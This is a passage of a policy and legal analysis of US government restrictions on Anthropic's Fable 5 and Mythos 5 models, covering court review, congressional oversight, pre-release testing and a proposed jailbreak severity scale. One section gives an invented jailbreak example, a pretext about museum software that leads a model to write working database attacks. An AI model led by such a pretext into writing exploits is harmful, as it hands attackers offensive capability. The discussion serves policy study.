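Public opinion rarely reverses an action against one developer quickly. A court can block the action, Congress can change the law or withhold money, and technical testers can check whether the restricted model is as dangerous as officials believe. Anthropic's lawsuits stopped most of the February measures, though not the FASCSA exclusion. The June order ended only when Lutnick decided to lift it.

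### Two kinds of court review

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required procedure. Xiaomi used it against the Pentagon in 2021. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) has its own review procedure with similar tests, and the government can show judges classified evidence in private.

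Export controls are largely exempt from this kind of review. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821 (*Administrative procedure*, 2024), the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on public consultation, hearings and judicial review don't apply to export-control decisions, with narrow exceptions. One exception covers civil penalties, so the Commerce Department must offer a company a hearing before fining it for breaking an order, but not before issuing the order.

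| | FASCSA exclusion | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| Court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice | Ordinary federal district court |
| Can judges ask whether the evidence supports the decision? | Yes, with deference on national security | Not under the usual statute |
| Can judges ask whether officials exceeded their powers? | Yes | Yes, but the error must be extreme |
| Can judges hear constitutional claims? | Yes | Generally yes |
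| Result in 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one | No ruling |

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that claims under the extreme-error test rarely succeed, because the challenger must show that an agency acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. A judge who thought Lutnick had probably misread the law might still have had to leave his order in place.

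This matters because most legal criticism of the June order was that Commerce had stretched its powers, chiefly by treating the use of a chatbot as an export. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as releasing it. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could use an exemption for software already widely disseminated. But arguing both points would be awkward for the company, because if using Fable 5 doesn't transfer the model to anyone, Anthropic hasn't disseminated it either, however many people have used it.

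Commerce had few better options. It could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule with the category that would have covered model weights. The Treasury's sanctions powers reach some cloud services, but Congress has barred using those powers against "informational materials". A challenger needs a specific prohibition of that sort, but this one is in a law that Lutnick didn't cite.

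Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government's legal position. His view carries some weight because he supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case (the D.C. Circuit lists him among those who filed briefs). He wrote that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by showing that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users. Section 4821 largely prevents judges from examining that factual question in the usual way.

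Constitutional claims would also have been harder to prove than in the Pentagon case, because Lutnick's letter mentioned only a security risk. A claim about lack of notice might do better in future, because the D.C. Circuit required advance notice for Hesai in August, after the June order had ended.

### Nineteen days against two hundred

The only known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its Canadian developers could no longer use the models it relied on. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)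 from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

Anthropic could have sued over the June order earlier, but a court probably would not have blocked the order before Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In March, Judge Lin took 17 days to issue an injunction. If Anthropic had filed on Monday 15 June and the judge had worked as quickly, the injunction would have come on 2 July. Judge Lin's final ruling came 171 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit's came after 200. At Judge Lin's pace, a final ruling on the June order would have come on 3 December.

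Judges can act within days in an emergency, as they did for the law firms that Trump targeted in 2025. But Trump had set out his complaints against those firms in the orders themselves. A judge asked to suspend Lutnick's order in its first week would have had to decide, with almost no evidence about the danger, whether to allow a possibly dangerous model back on the market.

Once officials lift a restriction, a court will usually dismiss a lawsuit against it because there is nothing left to block. Judges make an exception for actions that are too brief to litigate and likely to affect the same party again. Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls, which would have helped Legion argue for that exception. However, the company dropped its suit before a judge could consider the argument.

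Short restrictions can therefore escape the court review that longer ones would receive. An agency could suspend a valuable model, obtain promises from its developer and lift the order before a court rules. There is no evidence that Commerce planned this in June, but the next official considering such an order will know it is possible.

### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress can question officials immediately, but usually only a committee's majority can force them to answer. The four members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, two from each party, sent him 12 questions and asked for a reply within eight days. According to the letter published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, they wanted to know:

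- when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem;
- what evidence showed a risk of foreign military-intelligence use;
- whether the department had followed the consultation process for controlling an emerging technology;
- what would end the restriction, and who would decide;
- whether other developers would receive similar letters.

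Full answers would have settled much of the dispute about what happened on 12 June. Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, answered a few similar questions at the House hearing in July, after the controls had ended. S&P Global reported that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the hearing that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

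The hearing was about the bureau's budget, which gave members some leverage. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine its policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Members could make part of the money conditional on published criteria for these letters.

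Party loyalty limits how far Congress will go in checking the administration. In March, congressional Republicans were staying out of the Pentagon dispute, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*. By June they were somewhat more willing to comment. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat advanced hacking abilities as a security issue, but warned against depriving American defenders of good tools. The committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, complained that political appointees were making ad hoc decisions and leaving companies to guess how to comply. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* quotes both.

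### A bill that would fix half the problem

The most detailed legislative response to the Pentagon case is an amendment by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, to the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee (2026) listed it in a package of amendments dated 4 June. It would change Section 3252, one of the two laws Hegseth used. Before excluding a domestic supplier, the Pentagon would have to:

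- tell the supplier that it is considering an exclusion;
- share the information behind the proposal, as far as security allows;
- give the supplier 30 days to respond;
- send Congress its evidence, the alternatives it considered and its reasons for rejecting them.

The amendment would also bar the Pentagon from excluding a supplier for holding to its contract terms or declining to renegotiate them. Anthropic was in almost exactly this position in February. The gap in the existing law is understandable because, according to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had never before applied the supply-chain-risk label to an American company.

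But the amendment would not change FASCSA, the statute on which Anthropic's remaining exclusion rests. Judge Lin had already struck down the Section 3252 designation under the law as it stood. If Congress passed only this change, the Pentagon could exclude the next supplier under FASCSA and rely on the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of it. A complete reform would need to put the same protections in both laws.

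By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had passed another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Negotiators could still drop the amendment when combining the two versions, and the bill had not become law by early December. A House committee rejected a separate amendment prompted by the dispute, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

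If the House's January bill on remote access had become law, it would have strengthened Lutnick's legal position in June instead of restraining him.

Internal watchdogs could investigate either case. An inspector general can read an agency's internal documents and question its staff, so the Commerce Department's inspector general could find out whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before or after Lutnick signed the letter. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could compare how officials treated several developers. Neither can suspend an order, and their investigations usually take months. Inspectors general also risk dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

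### Testing before release

Ten days before the export directive, Trump signed an executive order meant to let officials examine powerful models before their public release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering a covered model to other trusted partners.

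The 30-day limit was a compromise. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

The scheme couldn't have governed Fable 5, which came out a week after Trump signed the order and well before the 60 days had passed. It might not have prevented the dispute even if it had been in place. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Amazon still found something new within days. Early testing makes surprises less likely, but officials also need a way to decide how to respond to flaws found after release.

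The executive order gives developers little protection against selective treatment. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But it leaves agencies' other powers intact, so Lutnick could impose a licence requirement under export law ten days later without contradicting the order. A developer that thinks the government has broken the scheme's rules can't sue over it, because the order creates no enforceable rights. After Kessler's warning in July, few developers will regard the scheme as entirely voluntary.

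The choice of the National Security Agency is also awkward for Anthropic, because the agency is part of the Pentagon, and an adverse decision would come from a department that is fighting the company in court. The agency does have the expertise needed to judge hacking ability, and it reportedly used Mythos while the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders also couldn't check whether a rival's model had faced the same test.

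CAISI would be better placed to publish comparisons. It has tested models from more than one developer, and both Kessler and Anthropic have cited its work. But the executive order gives it no power of its own, and it reports to the same commerce secretary who signs export orders. Britain's AI Security Institute is more independent of the US government, but according to The Next Web, the June order cut off its access too while it was evaluating the models. The government's reasons would be easier to check if such orders let outside testers keep their access.

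### How a shared score could work

Officials and developers also disagree about how serious a particular jailbreak is. In June, Anthropic and its partners began drafting a scale with four criteria to try to settle that.

In an invented example, a user tells a model it is restoring old software for a museum, and the model then writes working attacks on one type of database program. Testers try this jailbreak on two models and score each criterion from 0 to 3. The numbers are also invented, because Anthropic's proposal describes only low and high scores.

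| Criterion | Model A | Model B | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 0 | Model A cuts an expert's work from ten days to one; Model B finds only flaws that free tools also find |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | The method works on one type of program |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 | It usually works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | 1 | 1 | Only a small private group knows it |
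| Total | 8 | 5 | |

If the rule is that a developer must fix any jailbreak scoring 7 or more, officials can act against Model A, leave Model B alone and cite a written reason for the difference. If a jailbreak of a third company's Model C also scores 8, they must ask for the same fix or explain why not. Developers could also run the test themselves before a release and know roughly whether officials would require a fix, which nobody could do in June.

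The result depends heavily on how officials combine the scores for the four criteria, which Anthropic's description doesn't specify. Suppose a popular prompt gets a model to explain a flaw that every textbook already describes. It scores 0 for capability gain but could score 3 on each of the other three criteria, for a total of 9. Adding the scores ranks this harmless trick above the museum jailbreak, while multiplying them gives the trick 0 and the museum jailbreak 9 on Model A.

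Capability gain is the easiest criterion to exploit. Suppose Models A and C are equally strong and share the same flaw. Each developer can argue that jailbreaking its model adds nothing, because attackers could already use the other. Both models would then score 0 for capability gain, although they give attackers something that no weaker tool provides. The testers could prevent this by excluding any model with the same unfixed flaw from the comparison.

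Companies could lower their scores in less obvious ways. A developer that chooses the test tasks can pick easy ones that small models can also do. It can describe one broad jailbreak as several narrow ones, each with a low score for breadth. It has a reason to discourage researchers from publishing what they find, because a secret method scores low for discoverability. The firms drafting the scale sell or host leading models, so they could set the threshold just above their own known weaknesses, then press for action against a competitor that exceeds it.

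The scale can still be useful despite these problems. Industry specialists know more than most officials about how jailbreaks work, so it makes sense for them to help write it. But an outside body should choose the tasks, run them on every comparable model and publish how many attempts each one took. Anthropic has itself called for rules that regulators apply equally to all frontier developers.

### What critics of the June order asked for

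The most prominent technical critics wanted the models back and clearer procedures. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later passed 100, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

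The signatories accepted that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but said the models were "not uniquely good" at it. They argued that checking code for weaknesses is essential to writing secure software, and that removing the best models hurts defenders while Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. Many signatories used AI for security work every day, so they knew the subject well but were also personally inconvenienced.

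They disagreed among themselves about whether the government should regulate AI at all. If it did, they wanted rules based on scientific evaluation, made through a democratic process, enforced openly with time for companies to fix problems, and no stricter than safety requires. AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the letter, said in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate AI. Like Anthropic, the group objected to any standard that requires perfect jailbreak resistance.

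Legal critics' proposals overlapped. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to pass a law setting standards and a defined process. He noted that Amodei had argued, days before the order, that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. Six principles cover most of these proposals.

| Principle | Pentagon exclusion | June export order | Possible compromise in an emergency |
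|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A memorandum, written after the announcement | A named risk, without supporting facts | Give the company the details in confidence |
| Notice | An ultimatum, but no chance to answer the formal finding beforehand | Hours at most | Act first, then hear the company within days |
| A chance to fix the problem | Three days to accept a contract term | 90 minutes by a company source's account, then 18 days of talks | Restrict only the dangerous function meanwhile |
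| The same test for comparable models | Other suppliers had accepted the disputed term | No published comparison | Test rivals soon after acting |
| An end date | None announced | None | Automatic expiry unless officials renew the order |
| Independent review | Two courts, which disagreed | None before the controls ended | A judge who can see classified evidence |

The same-test principle can hurt users if officials apply it clumsily, for example by banning all comparable models. That would be fairer to Anthropic but worse for nearly everyone else. Applying the principle would also require enough expert testers to examine several models at once.

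### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials sometimes have to act before they can prove their case. Suppose attackers can use a new jailbreak to break into hospitals' computer systems. Requiring the government to give 30 days' notice would give the attackers 30 days to use it, and a public explanation would teach others the method. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer, found the government's case persuasive because, if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

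Wide discretion has other advantages. A fixed rule can become outdated within months as models improve, and developers can stay just below a published threshold. Judges also have little expertise in AI or intelligence work.

These arguments are much better reasons for acting quickly than for withholding an explanation afterwards. Commerce had 18 days to give Anthropic the evidence behind its order. Withholding evidence about the jailbreak made particularly little sense, since Amazon had already told Anthropic about it. The government may have had a stronger reason to keep intelligence about foreign users secret, but some of Anthropic's staff have security clearances and could have seen at least a summary.

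Urgency is an even weaker argument in the Pentagon case, because Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon's better argument is that a buyer shouldn't need a long procedure to stop relying on a supplier it no longer trusts. That justifies ending the contract promptly, but a finding that also restricts other companies' use of the product affects many more people and needs more justification.

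The Commerce Department already has a partial model for explaining an action after taking it. It often follows a private "is informed" letter with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The article argues that the department could have ended speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat, the necessary fixes and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. Such guidance wouldn't need to describe the jailbreak itself.

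A time limit would probably burden the government least. Lutnick's letter imposed its licence requirement "until further notice", according to News Times. By contrast, an emergency order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge finds good reason to extend it or the other side agrees to an extension. If export orders against a single developer followed the same rule, officials could still shut down a dangerous model within hours. They could then give the company their evidence within three days, test comparable models in the first week, and ask a judge for more time if the danger remained.

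Under that rule, the June order would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed it anyway. Officials could have kept the restriction on Fable 5 for four more days by showing a judge that the model's safeguards still needed work. Anthropic would have had a date to work towards, and customers could have planned around it.

The rule would work badly if judges approved every renewal automatically, which is a real risk when only the government can see the evidence. A court-appointed technical expert with a security clearance could reduce that risk by questioning the government's tests. Congress would have to create most of this by statute. An executive order could set similar deadlines sooner, but a president could withdraw it at any time, including during a dispute with one company.
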